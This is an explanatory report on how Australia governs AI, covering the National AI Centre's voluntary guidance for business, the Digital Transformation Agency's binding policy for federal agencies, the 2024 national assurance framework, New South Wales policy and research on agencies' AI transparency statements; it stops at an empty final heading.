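# Australia's National AI Centre and the Digital Transformation Agency: AI guidance for business and AI rules for government

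## The bodies involved and the assurance framework that governments share

The Australian Government guides the use of artificial intelligence (AI) through two bodies. The National AI Centre (NAIC) publishes voluntary guidance, mainly for business. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) writes the AI policy that federal agencies must follow. Neither has authority over the states and territories, whose governments run most of the country's public hospitals, schools and police. Federal, state and territory ministers therefore agreed to a separate National Framework for the Assurance of AI in Government on 21 June 2024. Assurance means checking, with evidence, that an AI system does what it should and meets the standards set for it. The guidance, the policy and the framework all build on eight AI Ethics Principles from 2019.

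### The two federal bodies

The NAIC began inside CSIRO, the national science agency. It was launched in 2021 within Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm, under Stela Solar, a former Microsoft director, Kyabram Free Press reported. The federal budget of May 2024 set aside $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and an advisory board, both in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). The centre moved to that department on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*, and still answers to it. Its main audience is small and medium enterprises, not-for-profits, social enterprises and First Nations businesses, according to the Australian Government Directory. It offers them guidance, tools and help in building skills, and in May 2026 it launched a website, AI.gov.au,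 to bring these together, as reported in GovTech Review's *National AI Centre launches online portal aimed at SMEs* (2026). The centre cannot compel anyone, so a company may ignore its current publication, the Guidance for AI Adoption, without penalty. Part of its role is to promote AI. In a slide presentation, Worrall (2025), its responsible AI lead, described its mission as speeding up "positive AI adoption" and growing an Australian AI industry, with public trust as the foundation for both.

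The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) belongs to the Finance portfolio, and its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) opens with a letter to Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Finance. The agency was previously in the Social Services portfolio and then in the Prime Minister's department, according to iTnews' *DTA to move from PM&C to Finance*. It is a non-corporate Commonwealth entity, which means that it is legally part of the Commonwealth (the federal government) and not a separate company or corporation. It advises other federal agencies on digital projects, spending and procurement, and can set binding rules for them. For example, the DTA's *Strategy and oversight*, part of its policy on AI in government, requires agencies to name the officials responsible for carrying out the policy. The DTA's rules do not bind private firms or state governments.

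### The eight principles

Data61 and the industry department developed the AI Ethics Principles, which apply to business and government alike. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) sets them out as follows, here in shortened form:

1. Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
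2. Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
3. Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not lead to unfair discrimination.
4. Privacy protection and security: they should respect privacy rights and protect data.
5. Reliability and safety: they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
6. Transparency and explainability: people should be able to understand when AI significantly affects them, and to find out when they are dealing with it.
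7. Contestability: when an AI system significantly affects people or the environment, there should be a timely way to challenge it.
8. Accountability: the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The principles are voluntary unless another rule makes them binding, as one in New South Wales now does for that state's agencies. They are also very general. The third principle, for example, gives an official no method for deciding whether a tool for sorting housing applications is fair, and much of the 2024 framework is about supplying one.

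### How ministers reached agreement

The Data and Digital Ministers Meeting brings together the federal, state and territory ministers in charge of government data and digital services. In June 2023 the ministers agreed to work towards a consistent approach to AI in government. A working group co-chaired by the Commonwealth and New South Wales spent nearly a year on the framework, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), and the ministers approved it in Darwin.

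Two things pushed governments towards a shared framework. The first was public trust in AI. A study from the Prime Minister's department found in October 2023 that this trust was low, and that government would need to build it before using the technology widely. The second was that governments had started to set separate approaches to generative AI, which produces text or images. By mid-2024 the DTA, Queensland, New South Wales and South Australia had each published their own guidance for public servants, and Victoria's information commissioner had made statements on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT.

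The working group used the New South Wales AI Assurance Framework, released in March 2022, as its baseline. The state framework took project teams through the risks of an AI project and had them document those risks and their plans for reducing them. The national framework describes New South Wales as the first government in the world to make such a framework mandatory, while the DTA made the weaker claim that the state framework was "one of the first in the world". The working group also cited the state framework as a model for assessing risk and listed it among the sources for the national framework's practices.

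### Five cornerstones

The national framework consists of five cornerstones, which are general arrangements that a government should consider having in place, and 27 practices, which the working group sorted under the eight principles. It covers both AI that governments build themselves and AI that they buy. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. People can disagree about what fits this definition, so the Australian Government added some practical signs that staff should start the checks. The project team or the vendor may describe the tool as AI, or users and the public may believe that it is.

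The first cornerstone, governance, covers who makes decisions and who is accountable for the results. Governments should adapt their existing decision-making structures rather than build a parallel set for AI. The business or policy area should lead, with support from technologists. Agency heads need to understand the AI uses they are accountable for. Their staff need enough training to judge an output, report a risk and explain an AI-influenced outcome to a member of the public.

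Data governance comes second, on the grounds that a model's output can be no better than its data. Agencies should keep datasets that are authenticated, reliable, accurate and representative, and the people in charge of them should understand their legal duties.

A risk-based approach means judging each use on its own facts, so that scrutiny and paperwork are in proportion to the risk. Under the framework, officials should reassess the risks each time a system moves from design to validation, deployment and then operation. They should also plan for obsolete systems and, in high-risk settings, consider a review body or risk committee. The framework doesn't draw a line between high and low risk, so each government has to draw its own. The level of risk depends on "the specifics of each case", including the field of work and the kind of data.

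Under the framework, governments should align with published standards "where practical". It names three international examples, including ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI.

Procurement is the last and most concrete cornerstone. Before signing a contract for an AI product, a government may need to settle who is accountable for what, how open the vendor will be about its data, which information the agency can see, and what proof of performance testing the vendor will provide over the system's life. Contracts should allow for rapid changes in the technology and avoid tying the agency to one vendor. Officials should also consider whether the vendor could supply evidence after an incident or complaint, because an agency cannot explain or review a decision if the only people who understand the system work for the vendor and have no duty to help.

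### From principle to practice: contestability

Contestability is an example of how the framework's practices go beyond its principles. The principle is a single sentence about a timely process for challenging an AI system's use or outcomes. The framework lists two practices under it, the fewest for any principle.

The first practice, "understand legal obligations", covers administrative decisions, which are official rulings on matters such as licences and benefits. Governments will ensure that any AI used in those decisions complies with the law on how officials must decide, including its requirements for legality, fairness, rationality, transparency, and access to reviews and investigations. Under the second, "communicate rights and protections clearly", a government should tell the people affected what their rights are, give them a way to object and seek redress, and make sure a human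 reviews the matter in good time.

If an agency uses AI to help assess applications for parking permits and refuses one, under the second practice it should tell the applicant how to challenge the refusal and have a person review the challenge. People can object to the use of AI only if they know about it, so contestability depends on the four practices under transparency. The agency should tell people when it uses AI in ways that may affect them, and governments should keep a register of their uses of AI, with the purpose and limits of each. Records of decisions and testing should be good enough for outsiders to examine. Explanations should be clear and simple, and frontline staff should be trained to give them. If a system is too opaque to explain well, the agency should weigh that against the benefits. If it goes ahead anyway, it should record its reasons and oversee the system more closely.

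This is a useful checklist but not a procedure, because it doesn't define "timely" in days or designate a body to hear the applicant's complaint.

Most of the practices use "should". Only a few open with "governments will ensure", and these cover human rights, discrimination, privacy and administrative decisions, where the law already binds governments. The firmest promises in the document therefore largely restate existing duties. An exception is the practice on overreliance, under which governments remain responsible for everything their AI systems generate and "must ensure incorrect outputs are flagged and addressed".

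### What the agreement commits governments to

In their joint statement, *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, federal ministers Gallagher and Husic and New South Wales minister Dib announced that governments "will align" their assurance of AI with the framework. The commitment is political, and the framework includes no penalty, no duty to report and no inspector to judge whether a state's rules are close enough. Each government writes its own policy to suit its laws and circumstances, and the DTA took on developing and piloting a federal version.

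The public statements promised more than this. Gallagher hoped that people could live anywhere in Australia "without anticipating operational differences between governments' use of AI". The same ministerial statement praised the framework's flexibility, but governments that used it would probably create some of those differences. The Digital Transformation Agency wrote of "measurable confidence" that any government's AI would fulfil the principles, although the framework provides no way to measure that confidence.

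### New South Wales in 2026

New South Wales shows what alignment means in practice. No state contributed more to the national text, yet for two years after the Darwin meeting it kept an ethics policy with its own five principles: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, accountability, and transparency. In July 2026 the state replaced that policy with the NSW AI Operational Policy, which adopts the eight national principles. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) explains that a government circular makes compliance mandatory for state agencies. It also describes the national framework as "not mandatory for the NSW public sector", so the principles bind those agencies through the state's own policy.

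Gliddon (2026) wrote in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* that agencies must appoint an accountable official and register every AI use. If registration shows that a use needs an assessment, the agency must carry one out. It must refer high-risk and critical-risk uses to the state's AI Review Committee for advice. The policy is not mandatory for local councils, universities or outside suppliers, and it does not cover ordinary automation that follows fixed rules.

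The assessment has changed considerably since the national working group borrowed from it. The 2022 framework, later renamed the AI Assessment Framework, could take more than 40 hours to complete, and agencies rated their own risk. Digital NSW, the state's digital office, found this too slow and too subjective. The state launched a redesign in January 2026, in which an official answers 16 questions about matters such as how autonomously the system acts, what data it uses and what kinds of decisions it influences. Built-in scoring then produces a risk rating, before the agency accounts for any safeguards. For low-risk uses, agencies receive a list of the rules that apply. For riskier uses, they go on to a longer examination of specific risks and controls. The national framework still recommends the 2022 version as its example of a self-assessment model.

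According to NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a chatbot that helps the public apply for government services would rate as high risk under the new scoring because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. That rating triggers a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, accessibility requirements and a referral to the committee. Another state could buy the same chatbot, rate it as medium risk, skip committee review and still comply with the national framework, which doesn't set risk levels. The framework can get governments to ask similar questions about a system, but it can't make them reach the same answer. A supplier that sells to several governments can expect those questions from each of them.

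Transport for NSW has followed the state's process closely in one case, and the result looks much like what the ministers described. The Audit Office of NSW studied the cameras that the agency has used since July 2024 to detect seatbelt offences. AI first sorts the images, and the system deletes those that show no offence. At least three people check each suspected offence before a fine goes out. Drivers can ask the state's revenue office for a review or take the matter to court, and the agency has published videos on how the process works. Both routes provide contestability, but they come from the ordinary law on traffic fines and would exist without any AI framework.

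The wider findings are more mixed. The auditors examined ten agencies that had the most AI in use or the most to gain from it. All ten kept registers of AI, but four recorded only the uses that had gone through the state's assessment. Of 15 projects in the sample, 13 had an assessment and the other two predated the requirement. Four projects had no cyber risk assessment. All ten agencies had worked out who was accountable for AI, but only five had considered AI in their risk management. The auditors judged procurement against the national framework and found that one of the ten agencies had considered what AI meant for its purchasing and contracts. These audits took place before the July 2026 policy, which the state's Office for AI expects to fix some of the problems. The auditors have given agencies until 30 June 2027 to assess every AI system that requires assessment.

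## The policy that binds federal agencies

Version 1.1 of the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 1 September 2024, ten weeks after ministers approved the national framework. It placed two main duties on federal agencies. They had 90 days to name accountable officials, the people responsible for carrying out the policy, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. They also had until 28 February 2025 to publish a transparency statement explaining to the public how they use AI. Accountable officials had to tell the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) about any new high-risk use, although the DTA said it did not intend these reports to stop agencies from going ahead. The policy recommended staff training but did not require it.

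Version 2.0 replaced this on 15 December 2025. It keeps both duties and adds rules for individual uses of AI.

### What version 2.0 requires, and from when

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in January that the first new requirement would begin on 15 June 2026 and all the others in December 2026. The announcement did not mention that agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with AI they already use. As of 5 December 2026, three requirements are in force, and most of the rest fall due on 15 December.

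| Requirement | Due date | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable officials | End of November 2024, under version 1.1 | Yes |
| Public transparency statement | 28 February 2025, under version 1.1 | Yes |
| Strategic position on AI adoption | 15 June 2026 | Yes |
| Owner for each in-scope use, and an internal register | 15 December 2026 | No |
| Responsible AI practices, including incident handling | 15 December 2026 | No |
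| Mandatory training for all staff | 15 December 2026 | No |
| Assessment of new uses | 15 December 2026 | No |
| Assessment of existing uses | 30 April 2027 | No |

The strategic position must emphasise how the agency can find and embrace opportunities to use AI. It can be a separate strategy, part of an existing one or other material for staff. Agencies had to plan how to use more AI six months before they had to start assessing its risks, though the DTA encourages them to move sooner where they can.

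The accountable official answers for the whole agency. From 15 December, each in-scope use case, meaning a use of AI that meets the policy's risk criteria, also needs its own accountable owner. The official keeps a register of these uses and their owners, which the agency must send to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) every six months. The DTA's *Standard for AI accountability* (2025) covers the duties of both roles and how to set up the register. Agencies may publish their registers but don't have to.

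The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* requires an agency to have a process for adopting AI, a way to teach project staff about the AI Ethics Principles, and channels through which staff and the public can report safety concerns. The agency also needs a process for handling AI incidents, with a senior executive or governance body overseeing the repair. An incident is an event in which an agency's AI leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or legal duties, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A near miss does not count as an incident, although staff could still report it as a concern and an agency may widen its own definition.

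### The test for an in-scope use

The appendices that begin with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* contain five criteria, and a use that meets any one of them is in scope:

1. The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm to people, communities, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
2. The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these.
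3. The public might interact directly with the AI, or feel a significant impact from it, without human review.
4. The AI uses personal data, sensitive data or security classified information by design.
5. The DTA has directed agencies to treat the use as an elevated risk.

These criteria are fairly broad. Software that ranks grant applications would meet the second criterion even if an official read every application and made every decision. Grammar checkers and web searches with AI features normally fall outside the criteria, as do early experiments that don't commit the agency to anything, risk harming anyone or create privacy and security risks. Uses in recruitment, policing, border control, health and education call for particular care but are not automatically rated high risk.

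General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. One official may use Microsoft Copilot to tidy meeting notes while another uses it to summarise a complaint. An agency can treat Copilot as a single use and apply the rules for its riskiest task, or it can assess each task separately. Assessing tasks separately reduces paperwork for the harmless ones, but it works only if the agency knows what its staff are doing with the tool.

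### The impact assessment, step by step

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency must check every new use of AI against the criteria for being in scope during design and document the result. If the use is in scope, the agency must begin an impact assessment at that stage and finish it before deployment. It can complete the DTA's tool or build the tool's provisions into an internal process, as long as that process gives a risk rating at least as high as the tool would.

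Twenty-one agencies volunteered to test a draft of the tool between September and November 2024, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases*. The draft was called the Pilot AI assurance framework, and the DTA renamed it to describe its purpose better.

The Digital Transformation Agency says two people in an agency carry out the risk assessment. An assessing officer, who might be a data specialist or the project officer, fills in the form and consults experts. An approving officer then signs off on the form, including the ratings. The accountable owner of the AI use may fill either role, and so can approve the risk assessment for their own project.

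The first four sections are a threshold assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information* directs the assessing officer to describe the AI use and tick the criteria that brought it into scope. In section 3, the officer rates each inherent risk (the risk before new safeguards) as low, medium or high. If every rating is low, the approving officer can end the assessment at section 4 and the project can proceed with plans for monitoring.

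A single medium or high rating leads to the full assessment in sections 5 to 12, where the officer looks more closely at specific harms, the people they might affect and the controls the agency could add. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values*, the officer uses section 12 to set out the safeguards for each medium or high risk and how they changed its rating, then chooses one overall rating for the residual risk.

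If an AI use has an overall inherent risk rating of medium, the agency only has to consider extra governance. If the rating is high, the assessing team must report the use to the accountable official, giving the reasons, the proposed safeguards and the residual risks. A board or senior executive must then govern the use. Once the agency decides to deploy, it must also report the use to the DTA and review it at least every 12 months. These requirements depend on the inherent rating, so an agency can't avoid them by promising good safeguards.

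The policy sets no level of residual risk at which a project must stop, so an agency can still go ahead with a high-risk use. The agency reports its decision to the DTA only after making it. New South Wales sends its high-risk uses to a committee for advice. The federal government has also promised an AI Review Committee, and in March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) expected to have details by mid-year.

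If the scope, usage or operation of a system changes materially after approval, the agency must check the assessment again and have any changes approved. Agencies should also watch for changes by the vendor, which could alter a system without any action by the agency.

### The technical standard and the chief AI officers

The impact assessment helps an agency decide whether and under what conditions to use a system, while a separate technical standard covers how to build and run one. The DTA adopted the standard on 31 July 2025, and it applies to both in-house and purchased systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government's use of artificial intelligence* (2025). It turns fairness, transparency and accountability into technical requirements and guidelines for each stage of a system's life. Lucy Poole of the DTA said that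 agencies can fit the standard into their existing checks, so it "isn't about adding more processes", as reported in Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*. The policy only "strongly" recommends the 102-page standard, so an agency can comply with the policy without applying it. The DTA is also preparing an addendum on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

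The role of chief AI officer comes from a different document, the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service, which Katy Gallagher introduced in a foreword dated 12 November 2025. Startup Daily reported that the plan expects these officers to "drive adoption and advocate for strategic change within their agencies". Their job is therefore partly to promote AI, while the accountable official has to make sure the agency follows the rules.

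Agencies have filled the roles in different ways. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), gave both to one executive, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. The Department of Social Services appointed a chief AI officer alongside its accountable official, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. Separating the roles leaves someone free to object if an agency tries to adopt AI before finishing its checks, but a small agency may not have two suitable people.

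### Who is exempt

According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), all non-corporate Commonwealth entities must apply the policy except the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, which are exempt for national security reasons. The intelligence community includes the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the Australian Signals Directorate, and the intelligence work of the Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs. Ordinary police and immigration work is still covered by the policy. Exempt bodies may adopt parts of the policy if this does not compromise their capabilities or interests.

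The defence exemption applies to the whole ministerial portfolio, including the Department of Veterans' Affairs, which handles veterans' claims. The department publishes a transparency statement anyway. According to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, the department updated the statement in February 2026 to disclose software that analyses the text of claim responses and a planned trial of a tool that reads claim documents. Staff still make the decisions. The update also dropped the department's commitment to review the statement every year, a review the policy requires of the agencies it covers.

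The DTA encourages corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally separate from the Commonwealth, to apply the policy but does not require them to, and it gives no reason for this in its rules on who must comply. The gap matters because some of these entities make decisions that greatly affect people. The National Disability Insurance Agency, for example, decides on funding for disability support.

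### What the transparency statements show

Most of the evidence on compliance concerns transparency statements, because outsiders can read them. Fifty-five agencies met the deadline of 28 February 2025, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. A few missed it because the DTA had been unable to contact them. The DTA reached two accounting and auditing standards bodies on 26 March, and they complied the next day, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*. By 31 March 2026 the DTA was reporting that all 94 agencies under the policy had published statements, and that 20 others had done so voluntarily.

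Independent researchers counted differently. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025 and found no statement for 72 of them. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, collected 110 statements and listed 30 other bodies that might be in breach.

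Much of the disagreement is about which bodies the policy covers. The list of 30 includes the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency, both corporate entities, so the number of real breaches is probably well below 30. The DTA's records were also poor. In November 2025 it gave Weatherall and colleagues a list of 92 supposedly compliant agencies, without links to their statements. One had ceased operations in 2014, and the researchers could find no website or statement for it. They also found 23 bodies with published statements that were missing from the list, and thought the policy should bind most of them. In March 2026 the DTA published a central register with links, as they had recommended.

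Many of the 110 statements gave little information. Five left it unclear whether the agency used AI, 14 didn't address human oversight, and another 19 repeated or paraphrased the DTA's standard. The Treasury's statement, for example, ruled out AI that the public may interact with, or be significantly affected by, "without human intervention". This could mean that the Treasury has no public-facing AI, or that it has some and a person checks it. As Weatherall and colleagues noted, the standard caused this problem by combining several questions into one.

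The DTA has since rewritten the standard. Agencies must now state separately whether the public may interact directly with their AI and whether it may significantly affect the public. They must also describe their safeguards and give contact details for reporting concerns. The standard no longer lists compliance with applicable legislation among the required contents, although Weatherall and colleagues had wanted the DTA to make agencies list the laws they had considered.

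Pan and colleagues found that the median statement has only 498 words, but by a standard readability formula, it takes a college-level reader to follow one comfortably. The researchers also had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, grade the statements for plain language, and none passed the test for simple words. That result deserves some caution because the model marked agencies down for words as ordinary as "assess" and "prepare", and the researchers checked its grades against a person's on only ten samples.

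### How agencies' statements have changed

Both studies examined the statements at a single point in time. According to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*, the APS AI Tracker saves successive versions of each statement and compares them. An AI model then summarises the changes.

ASIC adopted some requirements early. According to the tracker, by March 2026 its statement described an internal register with named owners, an assessment process built on the DTA's tool, and reporting of high-risk uses to the DTA. Version 1.1 already required the reporting, but the register and the assessments do not become compulsory until 15 December 2026.

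Social Services published a timetable instead. Its January 2026 statement included a table of the policy's requirements, and the tracker's summary lists most of them as "In development", with dates running to December 2026. The department's text supports this. On assessing AI uses, the Department of Social Services (2026) wrote that it was still developing a governance framework and gave a date of 1 December 2026. The summary is less reliable on training, which it records as having changed from "available" to "mandatory". This makes the change look more immediate than it was, because the department's table also gives 1 December 2026 for training.

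The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet appears to have missed a yearly update. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* shows that the date on its statement went from 28 February 2025 to 1 May 2026, a gap of 14 months. The statement was 13 months old when the DTA announced in March that every agency had met its publishing obligations, so an agency can count as having published even when its statement is overdue for review.

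New versions can also leave out earlier content. In April 2026 the Department of Education removed its commitment that the public would not deal with a chatbot, its examples of AI uses and its list of relevant laws, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*. The department also added that staff make all decisions.

There is less evidence on the strategic positions due by 15 June 2026. The Federal Police launched an AI strategy in September, three months after the deadline, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police*, but the force could have met the requirement earlier with a less formal document. The aged care regulator had promised to update its statement by the June deadline, and the tracker first recorded its finished strategy on 28 September, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*. But the tracker can run months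 behind. It did not record the 1 May statement from the Prime Minister's department until September.

### What enforces the policy

The policy is an instruction within government, not a statute. Researchers wrote in Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* that the transparency requirement is "binding in theory but toothless in practice". Weatherall and colleagues found in their study of version 1.1 that neither the policy nor the transparency standard created consequences for agencies that failed to comply. Courts were unlikely to enforce either, because they have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy when an agency breaches a policy rather than a law.

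Version 2.0 gives the DTA more information, but it doesn't introduce penalties. Agencies will send the DTA their registers twice a year and continue to report high-risk uses, as version 1.1 already required. The DTA can also bring a use into scope by declaring it an elevated risk. It could use all this to find agencies that are behind and press them to catch up, as it already does in regular briefings for accountable officials. The public will be able to follow this only if agencies choose to publish their registers.

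From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to privacy law will require many federal agencies to publish information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies. Ignoring this duty will be against the law, unlike skipping an impact assessment.

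## The National AI Centre's voluntary guidance for business

Private companies that use AI must follow general laws that apply whatever technology they use, but no equivalent of the DTA policy binds them. The National AI Centre's advice to them is voluntary. It began in September 2024 with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of ten recommended safeguards called "guardrails". The standard was mainly for deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their own work, such as an accounting firm that buys a chatbot. The company that built the chatbot is a developer.

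### The mandatory guardrails and what became of them

On 5 September 2024 the government also published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. According to The Global Legal Post, the guardrails would have created duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI and of general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks. Nine of the ten closely matched the voluntary guardrails, so a firm that adopted the voluntary standard would have been partly prepared for the mandatory rules. The tenth would have required organisations to demonstrate and certify their compliance, in place of the voluntary guardrail on engaging with the people a system affects.

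Under the government's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, there will be no standalone AI Act and no mandatory guardrails of the kind proposed in 2024, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) lists the plan's three goals as capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe.

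The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, gives reasons for relying on existing law but doesn't mention the 2024 proposal. It says that Australia already has strong laws that are largely technology-neutral, and that regulators are best placed to judge harm in the sectors they know. The department also wanted room to respond as understanding of AI improves. It cited a Treasury review which found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other products.

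The plan includes targeted measures, such as making non-consensual deepfakes a crime and considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps. It also sets up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise regulators. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) put the institute's funding at A$30 million. The department left open the possibility of more regulation. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that in November 2026 the government announced mandatory duties for developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and a regulator to enforce them. Those duties would not cover an employer that merely uses AI to rank job applicants.

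### Six practices

The National AI Centre released its *Guidance for AI Adoption* on 21 October 2025, six weeks before the plan. It had started work on an update in late 2024. Firms with more experience of AI found the ten guardrails useful, but most of the industry wanted something shorter and easier to act on. The centre therefore wrote two versions of the new guidance.

The shorter version, Foundations, is for organisations in the early stages of adopting AI. The National AI Centre lists 30 actions in it, 13 for getting started and 17 as next steps:

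1. Decide who is accountable. Put a senior leader in charge of all AI use and write an AI policy. Then name and train a person for each system, agree with suppliers who is responsible for what, and expand the policy into a governance framework.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly. Work out whom the AI may affect, especially vulnerable groups, and give people a way to challenge its decisions. Then consult staff and customers throughout the system's life and look for patterns in their feedback.
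3. Measure and manage risks. Screen AI uses to find any that are unacceptable or need extra attention. Then set up processes for managing AI risks, assess and control the risks of each use, and investigate incidents.
4. Share essential information. Keep a register of all AI systems, including AI inside other software, and tell people about its use. Then document each system's limits, share information with suppliers and customers, and explain outcomes to the people affected.
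5. Test and monitor. Ask suppliers for proof of testing, test the system for its intended use, monitor it afterwards, and extend data and cyber security measures to it. Then try to break its safeguards and consider independent testing.
6. Maintain human control. Match human oversight to the stakes and to the system's autonomy, and make sure a person can pause, override or shut it down. Then train the people who oversee it and keep another way of doing critical work.

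The guidance lists a full risk assessment among the next steps, so an employer could complete all 13 starting actions and begin a riskier use of AI, such as ranking job applicants, before doing that assessment. The initial screening should flag such a use for more attention, but the employer decides how to respond.

### The longer version and the tools

The Implementation version is for governance professionals and technical experts. It expands the same practices into 74 numbered actions, many with several parts. Before deployment, for example, the person accountable for a system should authorise it in writing and give reasons based on the test results. Organisations should report serious incidents to regulators or the public within a reasonable time. They should also decide in advance what would make them shut a system down, and how they would tell customers.

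Most actions apply to developers and deployers alike. The National AI Centre marks those that matter particularly to developers "DEV" and those that matter particularly to deployers "DEP". Eleven whole actions are marked "DEV", including safety tests of general-purpose models for hacking ability and for information about chemical or biological weapons. Only one, reporting faults and unwanted bias to the developer, is marked for deployers alone. Building the mechanisms for human intervention is also marked "DEV", although Foundations asks every organisation to have override points. A small firm that buys a finished product will probably have to choose one that already includes them.

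The guidance comes with three tools. A screening tool helps an organisation decide how much oversight each AI use needs, a policy template gives it a starting text for its own rules, and a register template helps it record its AI systems. Under the longer version of the guidance, each register entry should include the accountable people, the system's purpose and limits, its data sources, test results, risk assessments and review dates.

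The longer version also contains questions for judging risk, which cover the system's technical design, purpose, context, data, autonomy and adaptability. Each "yes" indicates a higher level of risk. A bank that uses AI to decide on home loans would answer "yes" to the questions about significant effects and personal data, and also to those about autonomy if no one meaningfully checks the decisions. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance and decides which risks it won't accept. The questions don't include a cut-off between low and high risk.

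### What changed from ten guardrails to six practices

The centre says that it carried over every practice from the 2024 standard. The longer version ends with a crosswalk, a table that matches the old actions to the new ones. Grouped by subject, it shows where most of each guardrail went:

| Subject of the 2024 guardrail | Main place in the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Practice 1 |
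| 2. Risk management | Practice 3 |
| 3. Data governance, privacy and cyber security | Practice 5 |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Practice 5 |
| 5. Human oversight | Practices 1 and 5 |
| 6. Telling people about AI | Practice 4 |
| 7. Complaints and challenges | Practice 2 |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | Practice 4 |
| 9. Record keeping | Practice 4, mainly the register |
| 10. Engaging the people affected | Practice 2 |

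Some subjects became less prominent. Data governance, privacy and cyber security had their own guardrail in the old standard, but Foundations covers data governance and cyber security in a single action. Record keeping also lost its separate heading. The crosswalk maps two of the old testing actions to a part of the introduction called "Documentation and record keeping", which doesn't exist. It also cites action numbers that don't exist, such as 3.5.2 and 4.6.1. These look like leftovers from an earlier draft, because matching text usually appears one or two headings earlier. They make it hard for a firm that used the old standard to confirm that nothing is missing.

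The centre also added material. Much of the advice for developers is new, and the actions on retiring a system appear to be new too, since no entry in the crosswalk leads to them. The research firm Fifth Quadrant, which runs surveys for the centre, considers the guidance more prescriptive than the standard it replaced. The bigger loss came from dropping the mandatory guardrails, because firms could no longer treat voluntary compliance as preparation for a coming law.

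The National AI Centre moved its *Guidance for AI adoption* to AI.gov.au in 2026 without changing its substance. The six practices are the same, and PDF copies posted there in July are still dated October 2025. The web page has a new introduction, in which the centre asks organisations to keep clear records of decisions, testing, incidents and monitoring. The page also links to advice on cyber security risks from suppliers. Some numbering has been corrected, so action 4.1.2 in the PDF is 4.2.1 on the web page, and a contract that cites an action by number should specify whether it refers to the PDF or the web page.

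### What gives voluntary guidance effect

The guidance is voluntary, but companies must still obey the laws behind it. The National AI Centre's *AI and Australian law* lists the main ones. If a retailer's chatbot misleads customers about refunds, the retailer may breach the Australian Consumer Law, and not disclosing the use of AI can also be misleading. Anti-discrimination law may apply if a hiring tool disadvantages people because of their age, sex, race or disability. Privacy law covers personal information entered into an AI system and any new personal information the system produces. Since 10 June 2025, people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Employers must manage risks to workers' health and safety and can't shift that liability to an AI system.

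According to a video on the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices*, directors' personal duty of care under section 180 of the Corporations Act includes making sure the company has adequate systems for managing AI risks. The guidance describes what such systems could look like. Following it may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but compliance isn't a legal defence in itself.

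Contracts can make parts of the guidance legally binding. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool could use its contract to require the supplier to hand over test results, report faults and give notice of changes to the model. This works best for large customers, since a small business signing up to a standard online service usually has little power to change the terms.

Customers' expectations are a weaker pressure. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reported that many of the 2,010 adults surveyed in January 2026 thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Firms therefore have some reason to show that they use AI carefully. But customers can't reward good practice or punish bad practice if they don't know that a firm uses AI.

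### What businesses actually do

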